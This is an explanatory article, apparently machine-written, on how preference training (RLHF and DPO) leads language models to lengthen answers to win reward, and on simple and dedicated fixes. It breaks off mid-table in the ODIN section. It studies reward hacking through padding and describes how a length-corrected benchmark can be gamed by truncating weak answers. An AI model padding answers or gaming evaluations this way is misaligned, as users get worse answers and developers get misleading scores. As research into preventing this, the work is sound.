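# Dedicated fixes for length exploitation compared with simple length penalties and length normalization

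## Why preference training lengthens answers, and how a length fix is judged

Length exploitation is the tendency of a language model trained on preferences to earn more reward by writing longer answers without writing better ones. It is a common side effect of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, in which people (or an AI model standing in for them) compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. These choices are then used to train the model. Its answers usually get better, but they also usually get longer, often much longer than the answers that people marked as better.

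Simple fixes for length exploitation include subtracting a fixed amount of reward for every token (a word or piece of a word) and averaging an answer's log probability over its tokens so that long and short answers are compared on the same scale. Dedicated fixes include reward models with separate outputs for quality and length, reward models corrected to ignore length, and preference losses with a length term. Whether the dedicated fixes are worth their added complexity depends on how length influences training, and on how one measures improvement when the evaluations also favour longer answers.

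### Two training routes

Each training example has a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Preference training starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating good answers. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins by fitting a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single score $r_\phi(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other. Fitting the reward model means making the observed choices as probable as possible:

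$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls whenever the reward model picks up a feature that separates winners from losers, and it makes no difference whether the raters cared about that feature. The policy then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize

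$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

The KL penalty measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference policy's, and the weight $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that movement.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The objective above has a known solution: the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that expression for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the extra term cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference, and what remains is a loss that trains the policy on the pairs directly:

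$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big]$$

Here $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the values of $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the preferred and the rejected answer. This quantity is the implicit reward, the score that DPO assigns to an answer through the policy's own probabilities.

### How length gets in

Neither formula has an explicit term for length, but preference data do favor longer answers, though usually only slightly. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) measured two standard datasets and found that preferred answers were about 5% longer than rejected ones in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (a mean of 79.6 against 75.7) and about 8% longer in a set of Reddit summaries (37.9 against 35.2). *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports an even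 smaller gap, 956 characters against 940. The pattern in individual pairs can be stronger than these averages suggest. In the OpenAssistant test pairs used by *ODIN* (2024), the chosen answer is longer 66% of the time. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that always picking the longer answer agrees with 55.7–63.1% of the labels in three other datasets.

Some of this preference is deserved, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split an answer's appeal into "information mass", which grows with length, and "desirability", which covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxicity. With GPT-4 as judge, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But when the researchers repeated the same answer three times, it lost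 to the single copy, so length alone was not enough to win GPT-4's preference.

Human raters show the same mixture. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 participants, comparing answers to the same prompt. Length, formatting and refusal wording, which the survey had not asked about, tracked the ratings at least as closely as text measures of the qualities it did ask about. Participants who requested longer answers in their written comments also gave length more weight when rating, and those who requested shorter answers gave it less, so longer answers really are better for some users.

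It is harder to establish how much of the preference for longer answers is deserved. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made the most direct attempt, asking practising attorneys to compare legal documents that a model had written at deliberately different levels of quality. The better document was nearly always longer too. In a follow-up, the researchers kept the excellent document and regenerated the weaker one, making it longer than the excellent document by roughly as much as it had been shorter. Over 300 repeat judgments by 12 attorneys, the excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If reversing the lengths changed nothing else, length accounts for about 66% of the excellent document's original advantage over a 50% win rate. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is doubtful, because a longer regenerated document may also contain more useful analysis.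 The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57% for the share not due to length. In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning answers to clinical questions were systematically longer than losing ones, often without being better on the criteria that matter for safety.

This tilt in the data explains why answers get longer, but not by how much. Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on the dialogue and summary data. Its answers averaged about twice the length of both the preferred and rejected answers in the data, and many were outside the data's range of lengths. Lower values of $\beta$, which let the policy move further from its starting point, gave longer answers. Most of the growth came early. In one dialogue run, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). The win rate peaked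 at that point, while length kept rising.

Preference training lengthens answers because a reward model learns from pairs of moderate length but is then used to score whatever the policy writes. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 answers from a fine-tuned model with an ordinary reward model and found that scores rose with length. If longer answers score higher, training moves the policy towards them, and the data contain few examples at those lengths that could correct the score. DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit and never samples from the policy during training. Park and colleagues found little or no relation between DPO's implicit reward and length on the training data, but length explained 30–46% of the variance in that reward on answers written by the trained policy.

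DPO itself may also lengthen answers. The log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a long answer contributes more terms to the loss than a short one. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a proof that DPO's optimization is sensitive to length for similar reasons. If that is right, balancing the data would not remove the whole effect.

### Why raw win rates mislead

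Developers can rarely afford to have people judge every version of a model, so they use another language model as the judge. AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this kind, has 805 instructions. The model being tested and a fixed baseline model both answer each one, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

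Judges have length bias too. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) changed only the prompt given to the baseline model, which scores 50% by construction. The model scored 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. This difference, produced without any training, is larger than most published gains from a new training method.

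This bias is stronger in some judges than in others. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared several judges with human raters. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did and LLaMA-3.3-70B by 9.9 points more, while two small models favoured them by about 2 points less. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, among judges of medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a ranking 1.31 places better, after controlling for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the order of presentation. Part of that difference may again reflect real content in the longer answers.

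Length fixes are hard to compare when the judge is biased toward length. A policy that has learned to score well with a length-biased reward model will tend to score well with such a judge for the same reason, so a fix that removes padding can lower the raw win rate even if it leaves the useful content untouched. A fix that cuts useful detail, on the other hand, may look successful to anyone who only counts tokens.

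### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues proposed a statistical correction: estimate what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For a tested model $m$ and baseline $b$, the predicted probability of a win on instruction $x$ is

$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\tfrac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{std}}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

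where $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two answers. The model term captures overall quality. The length term takes the difference in length, divides it by its standard deviation and passes it through a tanh curve, which flattens out, so that extra length brings diminishing returns. The instruction term allows for the fact that some instructions are harder for the baseline than others. The procedure runs as follows:

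1. Estimate the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of every instruction once, from all the models on the leaderboard together.
2. Fit the remaining coefficients for each tested model separately, so that adding a new model does not change old scores.
3. Set the length term to zero and keep the other two.
4. Average the predicted win probabilities over all instructions.

With this correction, the baseline model scored 41.9% when prompted to be concise and 51.6% when prompted to be detailed, compared with 22.9% and 64.3% before. Across the models tested, the normalized spread of scores over the prompts fell from 25% to 10%. The ranking of models also moved closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models. The rank correlation over 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for that rise is modest (p = 0.07).

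Some sensitivity to length remains. An older GPT-4 version's score still rose from 21.6% with the concise prompt to 33.8% with the detailed one, and *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one trained model's score from 23% to 29% just by changing the length it was told to write. Some of these gains may reflect real quality, since a very terse answer can leave out what the user needed.

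The correction can also be gamed in a different way. A developer could truncate every answer to a few characters except the good ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The regression would then attribute the short answers' losses to their length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's outputs, the correction raised the score from a raw 3.7% to 25.9%. Mildly restraining the length coefficient lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

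Hu and colleagues tested the correction against human votes. They prompted GPT-4 in three ways and compared the answers with AlpacaEval's standard GPT-4 answers. They then built a second benchmark, AdapAlpaca, which matches lengths before the judging instead of adjusting afterwards. For each instruction it holds five reference answers, one for each 200-word band up to 1,000 words, and compares the tested answer with the reference from its own band. The figures are win rates in percent:

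| GPT-4 prompted for | Human votes, standard reference | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | Human votes, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 10.81 | 15.96 | 35.16 | 29.56 | 28.44 |
| Detail | 61.61 | 65.83 | 54.13 | 56.02 | 55.36 |
| Detail, relevance and logic | 66.70 | 70.16 | 49.37 | 58.88 | 57.81 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the length-controlled rate is unreliable because in every row it is further from the human votes than the raw rate is. The comparison is not quite fair, since those voters saw answers of unequal length, while the length-controlled rate estimates what would happen at equal length. Compared with the human votes on matched references, it is off by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points, which is better but still a problem in the last row. The prompt in that row asked for both more detail and better reasoning. When a model's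 longer answers are also its better ones, a regression can attribute part of their quality to length and then subtract it.

Matching references by length also has drawbacks. The bands are wide, so a 50-word answer may be compared with a 180-word reference, and GPT-4 both wrote the references and judged the results. Still, the benchmark shows that DPO does more than add words. On the TÜLU 2 models, DPO raised the standard AlpacaEval win rate by 4.73, 6.47 and 8.33 points at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. With matched references, the gains were 3.20, 5.10 and 6.96 points, or about 68% to 84% of the standard gains.

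### The other yardsticks

Reward–length correlation is the correlation between an answer's reward and its number of tokens. It is easy to compute and appears in most papers on the subject. Its main weakness is that nobody knows the right value. If longer answers are sometimes better, a perfect reward would also correlate with length, and zero would be an overcorrection. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that two popular fixes, balancing the data by length and splitting the reward model's output in two, lowered the correlation but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer. The correlation also depends on which answers are used to compute it. The implicit rewards that Park and colleagues studied would have passed a check on the training data but failed one on the policy's own output. In *One Bias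 After Another* (2026), a correction applied outside the data it was fitted on raised one reward model's rank correlation from 0.37 to 0.44.

A more informative check on a reward model is its accuracy on pairs where the rejected answer is longer, because favouring length gives the wrong result there. *ODIN*'s uncorrected reward model matched the human label in 70.1% of all test pairs, but its accuracy was 86.8% when the chosen answer was longer and 39.3% when the rejected answer was longer, which is worse than guessing. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as the difference between two such accuracies, which here would be 47.5 points. Both accuracies need reporting, because a reward model that simply favoured short answers would score well on pairs with a longer rejected answer. Accuracy on these fixed pairs also doesn't measure how a reward model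 will score the more unusual text that a policy produces after thousands of updates.

The remaining measures evaluate the trained policy. A quality–length frontier is made by training with a method many times under different settings, plotting each resulting policy's quality score against its average answer length, and keeping the best score at each length. *ODIN* based its main comparison on such frontiers. A method with a higher frontier gives better answers at every average length. But because a frontier keeps only the best scores, a method that gets fifty runs will usually have a higher one than an equally good method that gets five.

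A matched-length comparison needs fewer runs. It uses one setting of each method, chosen so that the average answer lengths are about the same, and compares the answers directly, with human raters if the budget allows. The result holds only for that length, and a method that wins at 230 tokens may lose at 150. Policies with the same average length can also vary their lengths very differently. For example, one may write 200 tokens for every question while another writes 50 for a simple question and 350 for a hard one. A length-biased judge could still favor one of them because of this difference.

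### The test for a dedicated fix

A dedicated length fix adds something only if it gives better answers at the same length than a simple control tuned with equal effort. That control can be a length penalty or a length-normalized likelihood, either of which takes a line or two of code. Shorter answers alone are weak evidence that a fix works well, since any developer can get them by penalizing length. Beating an uncorrected model shows only that the fix has some effect.

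A length penalty needs to be tuned as carefully as the dedicated fix it is compared with, because a poorly chosen strength can make the penalty look useless. If the penalty is too weak, answers keep growing, and if it is too strong, the policy stops learning or writes very short answers. When a paper searches widely over its own method's settings but tries the penalty at only one value, the comparison reflects the difference in tuning effort. If a well-tuned simple control and a dedicated fix perform equally well at the same answer length, the simple control is the better choice because it is easier to build and adjust.

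## The simple control: subtracting a fixed penalty per token

The most direct way to stop a policy from earning reward through length is to charge for length. A length penalty replaces the reward $r(x,y)$ with

$$r(x,y)-\alpha|y|$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\alpha$ is the price of one token. Everything else about training stays the same. With $\alpha=0.001$, an answer that is 100 tokens longer than another needs a reward 0.1 higher just to draw level.

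### What the penalty does to the policy

Park and colleagues solved the RLHF objective again with the penalized reward in place of $r$. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,e^{-\alpha|y|/\beta}$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and is the same for every answer to a prompt. The penalty acts only through the last factor, which multiplies an answer's unnormalized probability by $e^{-\alpha/\beta}$ for each extra token.

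With $\alpha=0.001$ and $\beta=0.05$, one extra token multiplies an answer's relative probability by $e^{-0.02}$, or about 0.98. But the effect compounds, so 100 extra tokens reduce it by a factor of $e^{-2}$, to about 0.14 of its original value, and 200 by a factor of $e^{-4}$, to about 0.02. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and get the same score from the reward model, the one that is 100 tokens shorter ends up about seven times as likely.

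The last factor can be grouped with the reference policy. Training with a penalty therefore has the same optimum as training on the original reward with a reference policy that already favors short answers. The penalty makes all long answers less likely, including those that need to be long, and doesn't help the reward model distinguish padding from useful content.

### Why a copied value is not a tuned one

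The same $\alpha$ has very different effects at different values of $\beta$. With $\alpha=0.001$, the penalty for 100 extra tokens multiplies a response's relative probability by 0.37 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and by 0.00005 when $\beta$ is 0.01. Changing $\beta$ scales the effects of the reward and the penalty in the same proportion, so each extra token still offsets $\alpha$ units of reward. A developer who wants to cancel a known bias of 0.001 reward per token should therefore set $\alpha$ to 0.001 whatever $\beta$ is, but one who wants a certain average answer length has to search for $\alpha$ again whenever $\beta$ changes.

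The scale of the reward matters in both cases. Two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still spread their scores very differently. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that multiplying all rewards by $c$ at a fixed $\beta$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. But a fixed penalty doesn't grow with the rewards. If the rewards become ten times larger, so does the bias per token, and a penalty that used to cancel the bias now removes only a tenth of it.

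Published values of $\alpha$ vary accordingly. A commonly copied penalty of 0.001 per character comes from *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a recipe for repeated rounds of preference training. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) arrived at 0.023 per character for the implicit reward of a DPO model. *Reward Bias Substitution* used 0.04 and 0.08 per token with $\beta=0.02$. At 0.04, the formula gives a factor of $e^{-2}$ for a single token, the same factor as for 100 tokens in the example above, though a policy may not reach that optimum in 600 training steps. *ODIN* tried values from 0.000001 to 0.001 per token. The units are also easy to confuse, and the difference matters because an English token is usually several characters long.

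Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, applied the same penalty of 0.001 per character to eight reward models with a strong length bias, then used each one to rank 184 language models on AlpacaEval. The penalty improved most of the rankings, but it made one worse and had no effect on another. They attribute this to the reward models' different reward scales. They also measured how much a language model's win rate varied when they prompted it to be concise, detailed or neither. This variation ranged from 12.1% to 37.8% across the eight reward models with the shared penalty, compared with 9.0% to 11.8% when a correction was fitted to each reward model separately.

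The penalty also did better on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs for testing reward models, than on AlpacaEval. In RewardBench, 60% of the pairs differ in length by less than 600 characters, compared with fewer than 40% in AlpacaEval, so the same $\alpha$ changed the AlpacaEval scores more. These results show how far an untuned penalty falls short of a fitted correction, but not how well a tuned penalty would have done.

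### The regression slope, and what a constant misses

A natural starting value for $\alpha$ is the slope of a regression of reward on length. In a sample of scored answers, the slope is

$$b=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,|y|)}{\mathrm{Var}(|y|)}=\rho\,\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_{|y|}}$$

where $\rho$ is the reward–length correlation and the two $\sigma$ are the standard deviations of reward and length. After the penalty, the covariance between reward and length is $\mathrm{Cov}(r,|y|)-\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}(|y|)$, which is zero exactly when $\alpha=b$.

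The formula also shows why different reward models need different penalties. *RLHF Workflow* measured an average correlation between reward and length of 0.19 for the reward model UltraRM-13B and 0.06 for its own. If both had rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and answers with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, their slopes would be 0.0019 and 0.0006 per token. The slope can also be negative. A reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained to recognize harmless answers had a correlation of about −0.3, perhaps because refusals are short. A length penalty would have made its bias toward short answers worse.

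The regression should compare answers to the same prompt. A reward model may give higher scores to all answers on some topics, and those topics may also call for longer answers. This produces a slope across prompts that the policy can't exploit, because it has no control over which prompts it gets. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows formally that adding a constant to every reward for one prompt changes the ordinary regression coefficient but not the optimal policy. Subtracting each prompt's average reward and average length before fitting removes these differences between prompts. The remaining slope is still only a starting point, because part of it may reflect longer answers being better.

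A constant $\alpha$ also can't adapt as training changes the answers. *ODIN* points out that the covariance between reward and length keeps shifting during reinforcement learning because the policy's answers do. Suppose the slope of reward against length is 0.001 at the start and falls to 0.0004. A penalty fixed at 0.001 per token is then 0.0006 too large, and the policy can raise its penalized reward by cutting useful content. If the slope rises instead, padding starts to raise the penalized reward again.

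The relation between reward and length may also be curved. A reward model could add a lot for going from 50 to 150 tokens and almost nothing for going from 400 to 500. A fixed penalty per token subtracts the same amount for both changes, so it corrects too little for the first and too much for the second. Some dedicated fixes fit a curve for this reason, including the correction by Huang and colleagues and the small network that *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains to predict reward from length.

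Finally, some prompts need long answers, but a fixed penalty subtracts the same amount per token from an essay as from an answer to a yes-or-no question. That would be fine if the reward model scored content accurately, because a useful paragraph would then add more reward than the penalty subtracts. But if the reward model gives too much reward for length on some prompts and too little on others, no single penalty can correct both.

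### An early test on three datasets

Later work on the length penalty, including *ODIN*, builds on 2023 experiments by Singhal and colleagues. They trained LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters, small and weak by today's standards, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. They used three datasets: WebGPT (general questions with human preferences), Stack (technical questions from StackExchange, with upvotes as preferences) and RLCD (dialogues in which a language model wrote deliberately better and worse answers). A panel of language models judged the answers to 500 held-out prompts per dataset. Singhal and colleagues warn that this panel may itself favor longer answers.

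Standard PPO raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and measured the rise in reward within each bin. The average of these rises, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, estimates the gain at unchanged length. This was 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, with the rest attributed to length.

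The WebGPT figure is uncertain because the old and new answers differed so much in length that few fell in the same length bin. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the share not due to length was 15%. Stack probably looks better partly because its answers were already near the length limit and could not get much longer.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on the answer's length, $1-\big||y|/L-1\big|$. This reward is highest when an answer has exactly $L$ tokens. They set $L$ to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They also tried sampling eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest, which requires no training. The table gives win rates against the starting model and average lengths in tokens.

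| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

On all three datasets, a reward based only on token count worked about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences. The judges' length bias can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT and RLCD the policy trained on length alone did better than the longest of eight samples, even though its answers were shorter. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy learned to lengthen its answers with description instead. If so, some of the extra length was useful, and a length penalty strong enough to restore the original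 length would have removed it.

### The interventions

Singhal and colleagues went on to test seven ways of holding length down, four of them during PPO:

- They tripled the weight of the KL penalty, from 0.04 to 0.12. Larger values kept the policy from learning.
- They scaled rewards by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation.
- They swapped any answer more than 24 tokens over a set length for a random one from the same batch, so that training never reinforced it.
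- They added a length penalty, replacing the reward $R$ with $R+(1-|y|/N)\,\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is a running standard deviation of the rewards and $N$ is close to the starting model's average length.

Their penalty is equivalent to $\alpha=\sigma/N$, since adding $\sigma$ to every answer's reward changes nothing. An answer lost one standard deviation of reward, $\sigma$, for every $N$ tokens, with $N$ set to 100 for WebGPT, 200 for Stack and 50 for RLCD. Using $\sigma$ adjusts the penalty to the scale of the reward. But the formula omits the correlation between reward and length and the spread of lengths, which also affect the regression slope. *ODIN* criticizes the formula for leaving out the covariance and tunes $\alpha$ as a constant instead.

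The other three interventions changed the reward model's training data. Balancing removed pairs until, for any given difference in length, the preferred answer was the longer one as often as the shorter one. Random pairing added 25% more pairs, in which the winner answered the prompt and the loser answered a different prompt. Truncation kept roughly the half of the data on which an earlier reward model had been least confident.

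The next table gives the average length in tokens and the win rate against standard PPO, where 50% means equally good. All win rates outside 48–50% differ significantly from 50%. A dash means there is no result. For the PPO interventions, this is because the reward did not rise during training.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
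| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Scaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Long answers left out | 127, 48% | – | – |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Balanced data | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Random pairing | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Truncated data | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

No intervention worked everywhere. On WebGPT, scaling the rewards cut answer length almost in half with no measurable drop in win rate, while a stronger KL penalty gave a similar length but a lower win rate. On RLCD, the same scaling lowered the win rate by 9 points.

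Balancing the Stack data gave the best result. The answers became shorter than the starting model's, and the judges preferred them to standard PPO's, which were over 100 tokens longer. Balancing helped much less on the other two datasets. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy after balancing was 52.6%, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

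To see why balancing could fail, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence in each training pair over several epochs. Its confidence stayed near zero for most pairs. Most of the pairs it learned to predict confidently were ones where the longer answer was preferred, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred. Length seems to have been the easiest pattern to learn from noisy labels.

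The length penalty looks poor in the table, where two of its three runs failed. One explanation is that there was little else to learn once longer outputs no longer raised the reward. That fits WebGPT, where nearly all of the reward gain came from length, but not Stack, where about half came from elsewhere. The penalty may also have been too strong. Singhal and colleagues report similar patterns with other values of $N$ and similar failures with a penalty that started only past a length threshold, but they give results for only one setting per dataset.

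The penalty worked in only one run, on RLCD, where it gave 72-token answers and a 44% win rate. Balanced data gave the same win rate at 82 tokens, and scaled rewards gave 41% at 82 tokens. With 500 prompts, each rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the results are too close to rank the three methods. They suggest that the penalty was no worse than the alternatives when training succeeded.

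The reward models in these experiments were weak. The standard one for WebGPT agreed with only 61.5% of the human labels. Later reward models are more accurate but may still have a length bias. Huang and colleagues checked the ten highest-ranked Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard in August 2024 and found a strong length bias in eight.

### Ways to set α, and what they cost

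A grid search, which trains one policy for each value of $\alpha$ and compares them all, is the most thorough method but takes the most compute. Singhal and colleagues needed about 32 GPU-hours for a PPO run that trained only a small set of added weights. *ODIN* trained all the weights of a model of the same size, which took about 11 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 88 GPU-hours. The length that a given $\alpha$ produces depends on $\beta$, so a proper search varies both. Six values of $\alpha$ and four of $\beta$ make 24 runs, or about 770 GPU-hours at the lower figure and 2,100 at the higher one.

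The results of such a search usually follow a similar pattern. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) swept the strength of a related penalty, which rescales rewards instead of subtracting from them. At the strongest setting, answers became very short and performance improved little over the starting model. As the penalty weakened, length grew steadily, while performance rose at first and then leveled off. The best setting was near where performance leveled off, because weakening the penalty further only added length. The exact value won't carry over to a subtracted penalty, but the same point can be looked for in a new search. That search also needs to include values that are clearly too strong, which can do damage that isn't visible from length alone.

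Using the regression slope avoids training runs. A developer samples answers from the current policy, scores them with the reward model and fits a line. Fitting the line takes very little compute. Huang and colleagues fitted a more complicated curve to 300,000 scored answers in 30 seconds on a single CPU, and they report that a few hundred answers are enough. Refitting during training would let the penalty adjust as the slope changes.

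Another method that takes little compute can be used when the training pairs come from the policy's own answers. Chen and colleagues sampled several answers per prompt and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Without a penalty, the winners were 1,031 characters longer on average. They then used random search to look for the $\alpha$ that would make winners and losers equally long, and a value of 0.023 per character changed the difference to −21. Trying a new value only required picking the pairs again from answers that already had scores. Like the regression slope, though, this method treats any advantage of longer answers as bias.

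The remaining approach is to choose a target length and adjust the penalty during training. *LACONIC* (2026) maximizes reward subject to the constraint that answers average at most $B$ tokens. It subtracts $\lambda(|y|/B-1)$ from the reward, which amounts to a penalty of $\lambda/B$ per token, and adjusts $\lambda$ as needed. *Leash* (2025) similarly raises $\lambda$ when the average length is above the target and lowers it when the average is below. The limit applies to the average, so hard prompts can still get long answers if easy prompts get short ones.

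*Leash* warns that the subtracted term becomes a large bonus when an answer is far shorter than the target length. An ordinary length penalty creates the same incentive, since it keeps rewarding shorter answers however short they already are.

*Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) adjusts the penalty based on accuracy instead of length. The penalty grows while the model answers at least as accurately as a reference model and shrinks when accuracy drops. This suits mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but open-ended conversation has no comparable check.

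Using a target length takes about one training run, plus some care over how fast $\lambda$ changes. The developer has to know what length to aim for, which is often unclear for a new assistant. In a comparison with a dedicated fix, the obvious target is the average length of the answers produced with the fix. If $\lambda$ settles, one run is then enough to compare the length penalty with the fix at matched length.

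## Reward models with separate heads for quality and length

A length penalty corrects the reward model's scores without changing the model itself. Developers can instead train the reward model to put the effect of length into a separate output, which they can then remove. *ODIN* takes this approach and compares the result with a length penalty at matched answer lengths.

### Two outputs on one network

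An ordinary reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, the feature vector $f(x,y)$. A final linear layer, the head, multiplies these features by a row of weights to get one score. ODIN puts two heads on the same features:

$$r^Q(x,y)=W_Q\,f(x,y),\qquad r^L(x,y)=W_L\,f(x,y)$$

The reward model has two heads, one that scores quality and one that scores length. The extra head adds only a few thousand weights to a model with billions.

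Human choices don't come with separate labels for quality and length, so the ranking loss uses the sum of the two scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r^Q(x,y_w)+r^L(x,y_w)-r^Q(x,y_l)-r^L(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Because the two heads' scores are added together, the length head can account for whatever length explains, so the quality head doesn't have to. Suppose the preferred answer is much longer, and it scores 1.3 higher on the length head and 0.2 higher on the quality head. The quality difference alone would predict the human choice with a probability of only 55%, but the total difference of 1.5 predicts it with a probability of 82%, so training does little to raise the quality score further.

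The ranking loss can't produce this split by itself. The sum of two linear heads equals a single head with weights $W_Q+W_L$, so moving weight from one head to the other leaves the loss unchanged. A correlation loss settles which head gets what:

$$\mathcal{L}_L=\big|\rho(r^Q,|y|)\big|-\rho(r^L,|y|)$$

Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation across a batch of answers. The first term pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards zero. It uses the absolute value because favoring short answers would be a bias too. The second term pushes the length head's correlation towards 1. The loss applies to the preferred and the rejected answers separately.

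An orthogonality loss, $\mathcal{L}_O=|W_QW_L^{\top}|$, is zero when the weight rows $W_Q$ and $W_L$ are perpendicular. It is meant to make the network represent quality and length along different directions in its features. It can't replace the correlation loss because features are often correlated, and perpendicular rows can then still give correlated scores.

Both extra losses have a loophole. If every weight in $W_Q$ were zero, all answers would get the same quality score, which satisfies the orthogonality loss and leaves no correlation with length. To prevent this, the researchers use weight normalization, which stores the direction of a row of weights separately from its size. The full loss is

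$$\mathcal{L}_R+\lambda_L\big[\mathcal{L}_L(x,y_w)+\mathcal{L}_L(x,y_l)\big]+\lambda_O\,\mathcal{L}_O$$

They set both $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_O$ to 1 without much tuning.

The length head is discarded before reinforcement learning, and the policy is trained on $r^Q$ alone. This requires no extra computation and leaves no $\alpha$ to tune, but it assumes that everything in the length head is bias. The quality head can still reward a long answer for useful content, but only if its scores have no overall correlation with length.

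### What the quality head learned

The researchers trained their reward models on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. They kept the English ones and used every pair of ranked answers to the same prompt, which gave 22,065 pairs. Both the ordinary reward model and ODIN started from Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama 2. For each, the researchers tried three learning rates and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. The accuracies are in percent:

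| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN without orthogonality loss | Full ODIN |
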